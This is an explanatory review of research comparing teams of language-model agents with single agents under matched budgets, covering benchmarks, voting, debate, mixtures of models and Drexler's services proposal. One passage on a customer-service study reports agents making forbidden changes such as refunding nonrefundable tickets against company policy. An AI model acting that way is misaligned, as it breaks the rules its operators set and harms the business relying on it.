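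## Teams of AI agents against one agent on the same budget

Developers can also have several separate models work on a task together by exchanging messages. Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system* is probably the best-known report of success. It describes the research feature of the company's chatbot, Claude. A lead agent splits a question into parts and gives each part to a subagent. The subagents search at the same time and send back only what seems most important, and the lead agent combines the results. The lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.

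According to *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, ZenML's summary of an Anthropic post, a team of agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests of research tasks. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

The gain of 90.2% is relative, so it could mean a rise from 40 points to 76. The fifteenfold figure compares the team's token use with that of a chat. The single agent also uses more tokens than a chat, because it runs many searches. The 80% means that scores closely followed the number of tokens used, not that extra tokens produced 80% of the team's gain. Still, if scores depend so heavily on tokens, a single agent with the team's budget might have closed much of the gap. The reported figures don't include that comparison, but other researchers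 have since tried it on other tasks.

### Five ways to organise the work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks that require an agent to act step by step. They tested 260 of the 270 combinations of model, benchmark and agent arrangement, because Anthropic withdrew one model before it could be tested on the last two benchmarks.

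The teams usually had three working agents:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an additional agent, the orchestrator, divides up the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also send one another a limited number of messages.

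The table shows average success rates for the best and worst kind of team on each benchmark:

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
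| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Relative to the single agent's score, the centralised team gained 80.8% on financial analysis, while the four teams lost between 39% and 70% on crafting. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

Individual runs suggest why the two extremes differ. One task in Minecraft, a game in which players make objects from materials they collect, was to make a wall from a stone called diorite. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check which materials were available and a third to do the crafting. But looking up the recipe takes one step, and every agent can already see the materials, so only the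 crafting was worth assigning. The team used tokens on messages, which left it fewer for the task than the single agent had.

Financial questions divide more naturally. Asked about a merger, a single agent searched sources one at a time and didn't cover enough of them. In the centralised team, one agent looked at regulation and news, another read the company's official filings and a third assessed the effect on its operations. None had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

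Kim and colleagues say they gave every system the same reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, and the same maximum number of steps, but other figures in their paper make this doubtful. According to the appendix, the single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could each take three steps in up to five rounds, or 45 steps altogether. The single agent also had about three times as many successes per token as the centralised team, although their success rates were almost the same, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens.

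If the teams did have the larger budget, their losses on crafting are stronger evidence against teams. Their gain on financial analysis is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from extra searching that a single agent could have done with more steps.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Over the six benchmarks, the single agent failed 53% of the time, independent teams 63% and centralised teams 54%.

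### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to all 260 results, to predict when a team is worth using. In this equation, the benefit of adding agents depends on how well one agent does alone:

effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × B

B is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when B is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which the paper converts to a success rate of about 45%. The practical rule is to try a team if one agent solves fewer than 45% of the tasks and otherwise to keep the single agent. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while a team has to use part of its budget on coordination however strong the single agent is.

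The statistical support for the rule is weak. If the 260 results were independent, a relationship as strong as the −0.236 would arise by chance 0.4% of the time. But results on the same benchmark share tasks, so they are not independent. The probability rose to 10.5% when Kim and colleagues allowed for this, and to 8.4% when they instead corrected for testing 19 relationships at once. Both exceed the usual limit of 5%. The 0.040 is even less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the position of the threshold is also uncertain.

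The paper nevertheless calls this "capability saturation" its most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's success rate (0.250) passes both of the stricter tests. But this is a different coefficient, and it shows that systems generally do better where a single agent does well, which would be true even if adding agents helped equally everywhere.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on software repair and command-line tasks. It correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases. However, each prediction was about the best of the four kinds of team, and a user can't know in advance which kind that will be. On command-line tasks, six models scored below 45% alone. The best team beat the single agent for all six models, but the four teams' average score was higher than the single agent's for only three.

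Each score in this check came from just 20 tasks, so luck could also have produced part of the pattern. Suppose a single agent and a team each solve half of all tasks in the long run, and the team solves 10 of the 20 here. If the single agent happens to solve 12, the team seems to hurt a strong agent, and if the single agent happens to solve 8, the team seems to help a weak one. Low single-agent scores will therefore tend to go with apparent gains from the team even when the two are equally good.

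Results for three newer models gave the equation mixed support. On web research, the models scored 34 to 45% alone and the best teams scored 48 to 50%, so teams helped, as the 45% rule predicted. But the equation wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be the best for all three models, when it was not the best for any of them. The rule is a reasonable hint about where to try a team first, but a developer would still have to test the team on the actual task.

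### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more tightly by dividing a fixed number of thinking tokens among the members of a team. They tested four models from three families on questions that require linking several facts, such as where the spouse of a film's director was born. The five kinds of team included one that solved a question in successive steps, one whose members debated, and one in which a judge chose among independent answers.

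Tran and Kiela found that the single agent was either best or statistically tied with the best system at every budget above the smallest, and it usually needed fewer tokens than it was allowed. With only 100 thinking tokens, teams did better. The debating team averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but neither had enough tokens for any useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent scored 39.0% and the debating team 38.0%.

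The averages include some cases where a team beat a single agent, especially with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one of the two sets of questions, with a budget of 500 tokens, the model scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% as a debating team. But Tran and Kiela found that the budget setting for Gemini models was unreliable. A single agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of its allowance, while a team produced more reasoning under the same budget because it called the model several times. The team may therefore have scored higher because it did extra reasoning that the budget was supposed to prevent.

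Tran and Kiela expect that a team could match or overtake a single agent that uses its context badly enough. An agent with the full record of a task has at least as much information as teammates who receive only summaries of it, but in practice models overlook facts in long or cluttered text. Each member of a team can work from a shorter, cleaner text. The questions in this experiment were short, so they mostly tested the conditions that favour a single agent.

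### Repeated sampling

A single model can use a team's budget to think for longer, or to answer the same question several times and take a majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency. Any improvement from voting comes from errors cancelling out, not from communication.

A 2025 study by Choi and colleagues allows an unusually clean comparison between voting and debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, averaged its results over 14 combinations of model and benchmark:

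| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Majority vote of five answers | 74.7% |
| Five agents that debate over two rounds | 71.5% |

The debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer but about three points lower than a vote on the debaters' first-round answers, which they gave before reading one another's. The agents therefore scored lower after doing more work, which a comparison with a single answer alone would not show.

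The debate also used many more tokens than a vote of five. Suppose the question and each answer are equally long. Five agents that answer twice use as many tokens as ten separate samples. In the second round, each agent also reads the other four agents' answers, and reading these 20 answers uses as many tokens as another ten samples. A vote with the same token budget could therefore use 20 samples instead of five.

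Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for the same problem in nine studies of AI teams. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a greedy pass, a single attempt in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. In 53 of these (43%), the team was no longer ahead when compared with repeated sampling. Against baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget, teams trailed by an average of 4.2 points, and they trailed on average in eight of the nine studies.

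The 70 surviving wins don't all show that teamwork helped, because repeated sampling may have had the smaller budget. A win is evidence for teamwork only if repeated sampling had at least as large a budget as the team, though a loss to repeated sampling on an equal or smaller budget is enough to show that the team wasn't a good use of its budget. The audit also includes several of the studies described here, so its averages partly repeat the same evidence.

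### Teams that software designs

Perhaps these teams did badly because their designs were too generic. Several research groups have built programs that design a team automatically, by choosing the agents' roles and deciding who sends messages to whom. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six such programs with a majority vote of five answers from the same model. They recorded costs but didn't force them to be equal. The results for GPT-5 were:

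| Task | Vote of five | Cost | Most accurate automatic team | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 87.4% | $46 | 87.0% | $39 |
| Advanced mathematics | 33.9% | $116 | 38.2% | $1,288 |
| Software repair | 57.1% | $286 | 56.0% | $227 |
| Web research | 83.9% | $67 | 81.6% | $126 |
| Financial puzzles | 57.0% | $478 | 63.0% | $910 |

The table shows only the best of six teams on each task, which favours the teams, yet the vote was still slightly ahead on three of the five tasks. On mathematics, the most accurate team cost 11 times as much as the vote, but another reached 37.6% for $147, only $31 more than the vote. That $31 would have bought about one more answer for the vote, which probably would not have closed the gap, since going from one answer to five had added only four points. At least one team therefore seems to have been worth its price on mathematics.

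Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that voting consistently did better than the automatic teams, but their detailed results include exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the automatic team DyLAN scored 87.3% on the science questions for $57, while the vote scored 83.1% for $87. The difference in score amounts to seven questions in a single run of 166. DyLAN also beat the vote at lower cost when both used gpt-oss-120b.

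The costs also include the search for a good design. Some programs try many designs on practice questions before settling on one, which the study then used for fewer than 600 test questions. A company with a million similar questions could spread the search cost over many more questions. Programs that design a new team for every question, such as the one behind the $1,288 result, can't spread the cost this way.

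Jwalapuram and colleagues then examined what the automatic teams did. DyLAN's agents had little to discuss, because they agreed immediately on about 70% of questions when they ran on GPT-4o and on more than 90% with GPT-5. Another program, AFlow, spends money searching for sophisticated ways for agents to work together, but seven of its 14 final designs only asked the same question three times and combined the answers, which amounts to a vote. Four of those seven did worse than the vote of five.

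### Teams that serve customers

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45% rule in customer service. A separate language model played customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and the agents had to help them while following company policy. Over about 7,950 conversations, they compared one agent with a centralised team built from the same model. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules.

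Yang and Shi counted only the tokens that the agents wrote, including their hidden reasoning, and set the team's limit according to what the single agent normally used. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so requiring equal totals of tokens read and written would mostly have penalised the team for giving several agents the same instructions.

The team did worse by an average of 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44. The systems passed the study's basic checks that they were working properly in 13 combinations of model and company. The team lost in 12 of these and tied in one. In the two cases where the single agent was weak enough to call for a team under the 45% rule, the team lost by 13 and 22 points.

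Yang and Shi found that such a team did not measurably reduce forbidden changes, such as refunding a nonrefundable ticket, although the main hope for the team is that an advisor will prevent them. The team also sometimes failed in new ways, by running out of tokens or never taking the necessary action.

Part of the problem was a flaw in the team's design, which Yang and Shi acknowledge. Only the database agent saw the descriptions of the database tools, so the orchestrator gave orders without knowing what information each tool needed. The database agent did not carry out about three-quarters of the orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi had committed in advance to fixing such a fault and repeating the experiment. They built the fix and tried it briefly, but didn't repeat the full experiment.

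The 28-point loss therefore measures how badly this particular team did, and a repaired one might lose by much less. The token limit doesn't explain the whole loss either. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in the two cases where the rule favoured a team, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens in a typical conversation.

Switching to a different model for the simulated customer also changed the result, giving the team a 10-point lead in the case where the systems had tied. Real customers differ from both simulations, so comparing even a well-designed team with a single agent would require a test with people.

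### What a matched token budget leaves out

A team can use more tokens than a single agent and still be worth using because it is faster. Suppose a report requires facts from four long documents, each of which takes ten minutes to read. One agent needs 40 minutes. Four agents can read the documents in ten minutes, and if combining their notes takes another five, the report is ready 25 minutes sooner. A user with a deadline may be willing to pay for the extra tokens. This advantage depends on the agents working in parallel. Agents in a debate have to wait for one another after each round, so a debate takes longer than a vote in which they all start answering at once.

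Token prices also differ between models. Anthropic's system used a cheaper model for its subagents, and a token count doesn't reflect that difference in price. Suppose the stronger model costs $10 per million tokens and the cheaper one $2. A single agent that uses one million tokens from the stronger model costs $10. For the same money, a team can use half a million tokens from the stronger model and 2.5 million from the cheaper one. The team gets three times as many tokens, although most of them come from the weaker model.

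Some tasks also involve more text than a model can take in at once. If the limit is 200,000 tokens and the documents contain 800,000, four subagents can read everything and each send 2,000 tokens of notes to a lead agent. Anthropic designed its system for this kind of work. But a single agent can also read the documents one part at a time, keeping its notes and clearing the rest from its context. It would take longer, but it would be a fairer comparison for the team than an agent that runs out of context.

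A human designer can also do better than generic or automatic designs. Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote the financial puzzles themselves and built a team by hand to solve them. For each puzzle, the team gets a month of share prices and a list of several investors' trades, and has to work out which investor could have reached a certain profit first. One agent identified the investors and the target, another found the relevant trades and prices, and a third did the calculations. An ordinary computer program ran these steps for all the investors in parallel and compared the results.

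| Model | Vote of five | Cost | Hand-built team | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | $170 | 22.6% | $245 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.1% | $15 | 36.1% | $5 |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | $478 | 96.5% | $555 |

With GPT-5, the hand-built team almost eliminated errors and cost 16% more. This is the clearest large gain at a similar cost in any of these comparisons. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the team because it still made mistakes looking up prices and doing the sums.

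The program may have contributed as much to the result as the agents did. It determined what happened next and selected the winner, so no language model had to keep track of several investors at once. A single agent might have done equally well if the same program had given it one small step at a time, but Jwalapuram and colleagues didn't test this. The designers also knew exactly how the puzzles worked. Few real tasks are so well understood, although many office procedures may come close.

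### One model in several roles

Most of the "specialists" in these experiments were the same model with different instructions. DyLAN's team for the science questions consisted of a general assistant, a "Theoretical Physicist", a "Molecular Chemist" and a "Cellular Biologist". Telling a model that it is a chemist adds nothing to its knowledge of chemistry, and all copies of the model have the same knowledge. When Jwalapuram and colleagues called all four agents "Assistant", the team scored 54.4%, compared with 53.4% with expert roles. The difference is too small to show that the roles did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

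The customer-service team had a more meaningful division of labour, since only one agent could use the database and only one could talk to the customer. But the agents differed in access but not in skill, so a single agent with both kinds of access could do both jobs just as well. The team had to coordinate without gaining any knowledge.

Kim and colleagues tested a few teams that mixed different models on web research. All seven centralised mixtures scored lower than a centralised team of only the stronger model, by an average of 12.6 points. Six decentralised mixtures scored an average of two points higher than the corresponding team of the stronger model, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions. Most of the mixtures combined a strong model with a weaker one from the same company, so the weaker model probably had little knowledge that the stronger one lacked.

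The experiments are therefore better evidence about coordination than about specialisation. They show that dividing work among several copies of one model often hurts performance more than it helps, especially when each step depends on the last. A test of specialisation would need models with different skills, such as one trained on law and another on medicine, and tasks that require both skills.

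## Why adding agents stops helping

In tests with matched budgets, a team of AI agents often does no better than one agent, but these tests don't show what would happen with ten times as many agents. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Bang Liu, Linglong Kong and Jian Pei try to predict this with a mathematical model. The model includes three limits: messages lose information, agents make some of the same mistakes, and each agent can read only a limited amount of text.

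### Voting up a tree

All the agents in the model answer the same yes-or-no question. In the simplest version they form groups of three. Each group takes a majority vote and passes the result up to the next level, which again votes in groups of three, until a single answer remains.

The reading limit is the main reason to use such a tree. If an agent can read 100,000 tokens and each report is 2,000 tokens long, the agent can combine at most 50 reports. In a tree, each agent above the bottom level reads only three reports, so the team can keep growing. Liu and colleagues prove that without this limit, an ideal reader with all the reports would do at least as well as any tree.

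The model follows each answer's lead over chance, which is how far its accuracy exceeds 50%. If three agents err independently and each has a lead of d, their majority has a lead of

1.5d − 2d³

When d is small, the second term hardly matters, so each vote multiplies the lead by about 1.5. For example, if three agents are each right 55% of the time, their majority vote is right 57.5% of the time.

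Shared errors and lost information reduce this gain. The model assumes that, with probability ρ, all three members of a group give the same answer, in which case the vote leaves their lead unchanged. It also multiplies the lead by γ each time a message moves up a level. If readers misunderstand 2.5% of messages and take a yes for a no, γ is 0.95. Together, these give

gain per level = γ × [1.5(1 − ρ) + ρ]

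If the gain is 1 or less, the lead shrinks towards nothing as the tree gets deeper, so larger teams do worse. With independent agents, this happens when readers misunderstand at least one message in six. If the gain is above 1, the lead grows until it reaches a ceiling. When readers misunderstand one message in ten, independent agents in groups of three can't exceed 94% accuracy, however many there are.

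### The organisation exponent

A tree of threes needs one more level each time the number of agents triples. Before it nears its ceiling, the final answer's lead therefore grows in proportion to N^s, where N is the number of agents at the bottom and

s = ln(gain per level) / ln 3

Liu and colleagues call s the organisation exponent. They compare the team with a single agent whose lead grows as its budget raised to the power β. While both are far from their ceilings, a growing team can overtake a single agent with the same budget only if s is greater than β.

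Suppose that γ is 0.95 and β is 0.3:

| System | Gain per level | Exponent | Increase in lead when the budget triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, ρ = 0 | 1.425 | 0.32 | 43% |
| Single agent | | 0.30 | 39% |
| Team, ρ = 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.26 | 33% |

A small rise in shared errors reverses the winner. In this example, the team loses its advantage once ρ exceeds about 0.07.

Even the team with independent errors gains little. It spends part of its budget on messages, so it needs a minimum budget before it can outperform a single agent. According to the formulas, that minimum is about 11,000 tokens if each message is 100 tokens long. With a hundred times that budget, the team's lead over chance would still be only about 11% larger than the single agent's.

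Larger groups do somewhat better. With the same γ and no shared errors, groups of five have an exponent of 0.36. But Liu and colleagues prove that s can never exceed 0.5 for majority votes of this kind, so a team of voters can't outgrow a single agent whose β is 0.5 or more. They don't measure β for any real model, so it's unclear how often real teams meet the condition.

Liu and colleagues tested their model on simulated votes generated by its own rules. With γ at 0.6, for instance, the formula predicts that groups of five stop helping once ρ exceeds 0.24, and the simulated teams did collapse around that value. This confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show that AI agents behave this way. Liu and colleagues also argue that the experiments by Kim and colleagues fit the model, but they did not measure s and β for those teams and use them to predict the results.

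The weakest assumption is that ρ stays the same at every level, which Liu and colleagues make to simplify the mathematics. With perfect messages, their formulas imply that a deep enough tree would approach 100% accuracy even if ρ were 0.9. That can't be right for copies of one model that all give the same wrong answer, because every group would pass that answer up. Voting removes independent mistakes at the lower levels, so the mistakes that reach the higher levels are mostly shared. A team of copies would therefore probably stop improving sooner than the formulas suggest.

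### When everyone has the same evidence

Agents can also talk to one another before they decide. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses information theory to work out when they could learn anything new from doing so. Suppose five copies of a model receive the same exam question and nothing else. Everything they write comes from that question and from chance, so a perfect reasoner who had read the question would learn nothing more about the answer from their discussion.

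Real models are not perfect reasoners. One copy may find a step that another missed, so discussion can still help, just as longer thinking or more samples can. The argument doesn't prove that a debate must do worse than a vote on the same budget.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting on 250 exam questions, using a small model with 8 billion parameters. Five agents that debated for three rounds scored 56.7%, while a vote of 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with about 30% fewer tokens. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error. In a third version, the debating agents received messages about unrelated questions instead of each other's real messages and still scored 55.0%, so the content of the messages seems to have made little difference.

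Communication helps more when agents hold different evidence, although sharing only some of it may not be enough. Suppose three agents each see the result of a different coin toss, and the team must determine whether the number of heads is odd. Two agents who share their results still know nothing about the answer, because it also depends on the third coin.

### When discussion spoils right answers

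A discussion can correct wrong answers, but it can also talk agents out of right ones. Suppose each round corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. If a share p of the agents is right beforehand, that share changes by

0.3(1 − p) − 0.1p

The two effects cancel at p = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. Above that level, discussion lowers accuracy:

| Accuracy before | Gain from corrections | Loss from spoiled answers | Accuracy after |
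|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 points | 6 points | 66% |
| 75% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 90% | 3 points | 9 points | 84% |

Further rounds bring all three teams closer to 75%. Teams tend to help weak agents more than strong ones, perhaps partly because strong agents have few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that could become wrong.

The calculation assumes that the two rates don't depend on how many colleagues are right. But an agent with a wrong answer is probably more likely to correct it if four colleagues are right than if only one is, so the threshold will vary from question to question.

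An outside check can raise the threshold. If a program's tests blocked nine out of ten harmful changes and let every correction through, discussion would make only 1% of right answers wrong, and the threshold would rise to 97%.

Discussion also makes agreement a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. On the exam questions, the debating agents unanimously settled on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

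### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also designed a task that gave the agents information to share. Five copies of the small model had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Six other criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of those. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because the group can find the best candidate only by pooling what its members know.

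| Method | Right answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Guessing | 25.0% | |
| Placebo debate, with messages about other questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote of 5 answers | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote of 30 answers | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Debate beat a vote on nearly the same budget by 17 points, but the debating agents still did worse than guessing. The vote was a very weak baseline because most of each agent's evidence pointed to the wrong candidate, so extra votes only made a wrong majority more likely.

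Agents gave more right answers in the placebo debate, where they read messages about other questions, than in the real one. This suggests that they did not gain by pooling their evidence, though the placebo debate also used 48% more tokens. When all four colleagues named the same wrong candidate as an agent, the agent changed its answer only 4% of the time in the real debate, but 63% of the time in the placebo. The irrelevant messages probably just made agents less likely to keep the wrong candidate and left them close to guessing.

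The agents also never shared most of the useful evidence. All five agents mentioned all their private criteria on only 6% of questions. A larger model that reasons before it answers did no better in a trial with 50 questions. It got every question right when it had all the evidence but none when the evidence was split among agents, and 94% of the text it wrote was private reasoning rather than messages.

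Today's strongest models may share evidence much more fully than these two. The split was also artificial, since all the evidence fitted into one short prompt. A single reader given each agent's criteria unchanged would probably have chosen correctly most of the time, at a small fraction of the cost. Splitting evidence makes more sense when the evidence is confidential or too long for one agent to read.

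### Counting effective channels

Copies of one model add little, but a team of different models might add more. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that a team's success depends on its effective channels, which are sources of evidence that do not repeat one another, so two agents that reason in almost the same way count as one channel.

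In one model, each channel reveals a fixed share of the information still missing. If that share is 30%, one channel leaves 70% missing, two leave 49% and eight leave about 6%. Each new channel adds less than the one before, and an agent that only repeats an existing channel adds nothing.

Yang and colleagues estimate the number of channels without knowing the right answers. They turn each agent's output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how similar the lists are. Their estimate, K*, is 1 if all the outputs are alike and equals the number of agents if the outputs have nothing in common. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.9, where 1 means identical, have a K* of 1.22.

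K* can rise because agents express themselves differently, even if they make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues gave some agents personas through instructions such as "You are a careful logician". In votes on science questions, personas alone raised K* by 0.15 and accuracy by 0.2 points, while using different models raised K* by 0.04 and accuracy by 2.5 points.

In one study's best-known result, two agents with different models and personas scored 67.7% when they voted, while sixteen identical agents scored 65.3%. The 65.3% is an average over three models, each tested in its own team, so the comparison doesn't show whether the mixed pair beat the best single-model team.

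Yang and colleagues give enough detail to compare the mixture of models with the best model on one benchmark, a set of formal logic questions. When all the agents had personas and voted, the mixture scored 3 to 4 points higher with two, eight or twelve agents and 1 to 2 points lower with four or sixteen, differences of at most five questions. Without personas, the mixture scored 4 to 6 points higher in teams of four or more, which is better evidence that combining different models helped.

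The evidence that personas help teams of agents is weaker than it looks. In one test, a team of two identical GPT-5-mini agents got no logic questions right, while the same model with personas got 36% right. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the zero was probably caused by a fault in the ordinary prompt or in the program that read the answers. The personas may have fixed that fault rather than added useful diversity.

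### Mixing models or resampling the best one

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) introduced a method in which several models answer a question and another model combines their answers into a new one. It reported that using more models, and more varied ones, can improve the results. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) re-examined the method in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about mixing models.

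Li and colleagues replaced the six different models with six answers from the strongest of them and kept the same combining model. They called this Self-MoA. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers to everyday requests against a set of reference answers, the win rates were:

| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The other five models, one answer each | 25.4 to 43.9% |
| Strongest model, one answer | 53.1% |
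| Six different models, combined | 59.1% |
| Six answers from the strongest model, combined | 65.7% |

The mixture beat its best member's single answer, but lost when that member could also give six.

Li and colleagues tested about 70 sets of answers on each of three tasks, measuring the average quality and diversity of the answers in each set. Raising quality by one standard deviation improved the combined score by 2.6 to 4.7 points, while the same increase in diversity improved it by 1.4 to 2.8 points. Adding weaker models to increase diversity could therefore lower the score overall.

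Li and colleagues then looked for conditions that would favour a mixture of models. They combined questions on general knowledge, code and mathematics, and used three models that were each best at one subject. The two best mixtures beat repeated answers from the best all-round model by only 0.17 and 0.35 points. Sending each question to the specialist in its subject, and combining six of that model's answers, beat the best mixture by 2.7 points.

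### What could reconcile the findings

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Yang and colleagues showed that a mixture beats the average of its models, while Li and colleagues showed that it can lose to the best one. A similar difference in comparison may explain why the 2024 paper also found an advantage for several models over repeated answers from one. Li and colleagues suspect that those repeated answers came from a weaker model than the one they used, but the 2024 paper does not name the model.

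The size of the quality gap also matters, and the tree model gives a rough estimate of how large it can be before mixing models stops helping. In the earlier example, suppose that mixing models lowers ρ from 0.2 to 0. In a team of three, the mixture wins if its members' average lead over chance is at least 93% of the best model's. In a team of 81, which votes four times, 76% is enough. A large team can therefore include weaker members than a small one, provided that they make different mistakes.

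Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, add a third condition, which is how well the team picks among its members' answers. A mixture beats its best model if the judge can capture more than this share of the possible gain:

(best model − average member) / (perfect choice − average member)

Suppose three models score 70, 60 and 50, and a judge who always picked the best of their answers would score 80. A judge who picks at random scores 60 on average, so a judge has to gain at least half of the 20 points between random and perfect picking to match the best model. If the models score 70, 69 and 68 instead, and perfect picking still scores 80, the judge needs only 1 of 11 points, or about 9%.

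The gains from Self-MoA and from ordinary repeated sampling suggest that a judge can benefit from choosing among one model's repeated answers, which the formula assumes it cannot. If resampling raised the best model from 70 to 75, the judge in the first example would have to capture three-quarters of the possible gain.

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested teams of three on 42 tasks, including coding, ethics and summarising. They measured how often a team's answer beat a single answer from Claude Opus, with 50% meaning a tie. The judges who chose the answers also scored them at first, so two independent judges later scored them again:

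| Team | Method | First scores | Independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Judges choose | 81% | 61% |
| Claude Opus three times | Judges choose | 51% | 50% |
| Three different models | Members vote | 50% | 51% |
| Three different models | A model combines the answers | 18% | 31% |

Diversity helped only when judges chose the answer, and more than half of that advantage disappeared under independent scoring. Combining answers did poorly, which conflicts with the 2024 paper's finding that combining them worked significantly better than having a model pick one. A good judge therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Maryanskyy and colleagues call their account a hypothesis.

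A fairer test would compare a mixture of models with repeated answers from its best member under voting, judging and combining, keeping the models, tasks and budget the same. So far, researchers have mostly tested these methods on different models and tasks, so they can't tell how much of the disagreement between results comes from diversity and how much from the way a team uses it.

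## Whether the analogy with firms carries over to AI

People specialise because they have too little time to learn everything and can't copy what they know. They also communicate slowly and have interests of their own, which makes it harder to work together. AI systems only partly share these limits, so the success of firms doesn't by itself show that developers should build general AI out of specialists. Eric Drexler proposed building it this way shortly before large language models changed the field.

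### General intelligence as a set of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calls his proposal Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service does a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for instance, may need to know a lot about history, chemistry and human motives, but it doesn't need any aim beyond finishing the translation. Drexler contrasts this with a common picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which a single agent can do nearly any mental task, pursues goals in the world and modifies itself to become more capable.

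In Drexler's proposal, AI improves through research and development, which is a set of tasks. If advances in AI can speed up every human task, they can also speed up the parts of AI research that people still do, and that research then produces further advances. No system has to modify itself, because some systems build and test others.

General ability also comes from services that work together to develop new ones. Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its operations, and no such service exists. One service would ask the hospital what it needs, another would propose designs, and others would train the new system, test it and monitor its performance. None of them can do everything, but together they could produce a service for almost any task. In an earlier talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS)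 serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

The proposal still includes agents. A self-driving car, for example, has to plan and act, but it is a product with a limited job. Its developers can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and send every car the same tested upgrade, so the cars don't have to learn separately the way human drivers do. Drexler argues that once such products and the services that develop them exist, a single agent that does everything would add little.

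### What language models changed

Drexler had expected separate systems to provide separate services. By 2023, one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler acknowledged that year that this significantly weakened his argument that a general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services, though he didn't consider it decisive. He also wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that developers would probably build them.

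He kept the rest of the proposal. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions, so generality makes specialisation easier. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more useful or safer than an organised system of task-focused ones. But in the revised proposal, much of the general ability comes from the general model that developers turn into specialists, whereas in 2019 it was a property of the whole collection.

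Drexler's 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes large models that interpret a request and delegate parts of it to smaller specialists, so that generality becomes one more specialised role. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model uses 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni is good evidence that a general model benefits from specialised tools, but the system still needs that model to choose among them.

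Drexler also makes an argument about training compute, which grows with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A larger model needs proportionally more tokens, so a model with ten times the parameters takes about a hundred times the compute. The compute used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, which together would have ten times as many parameters.

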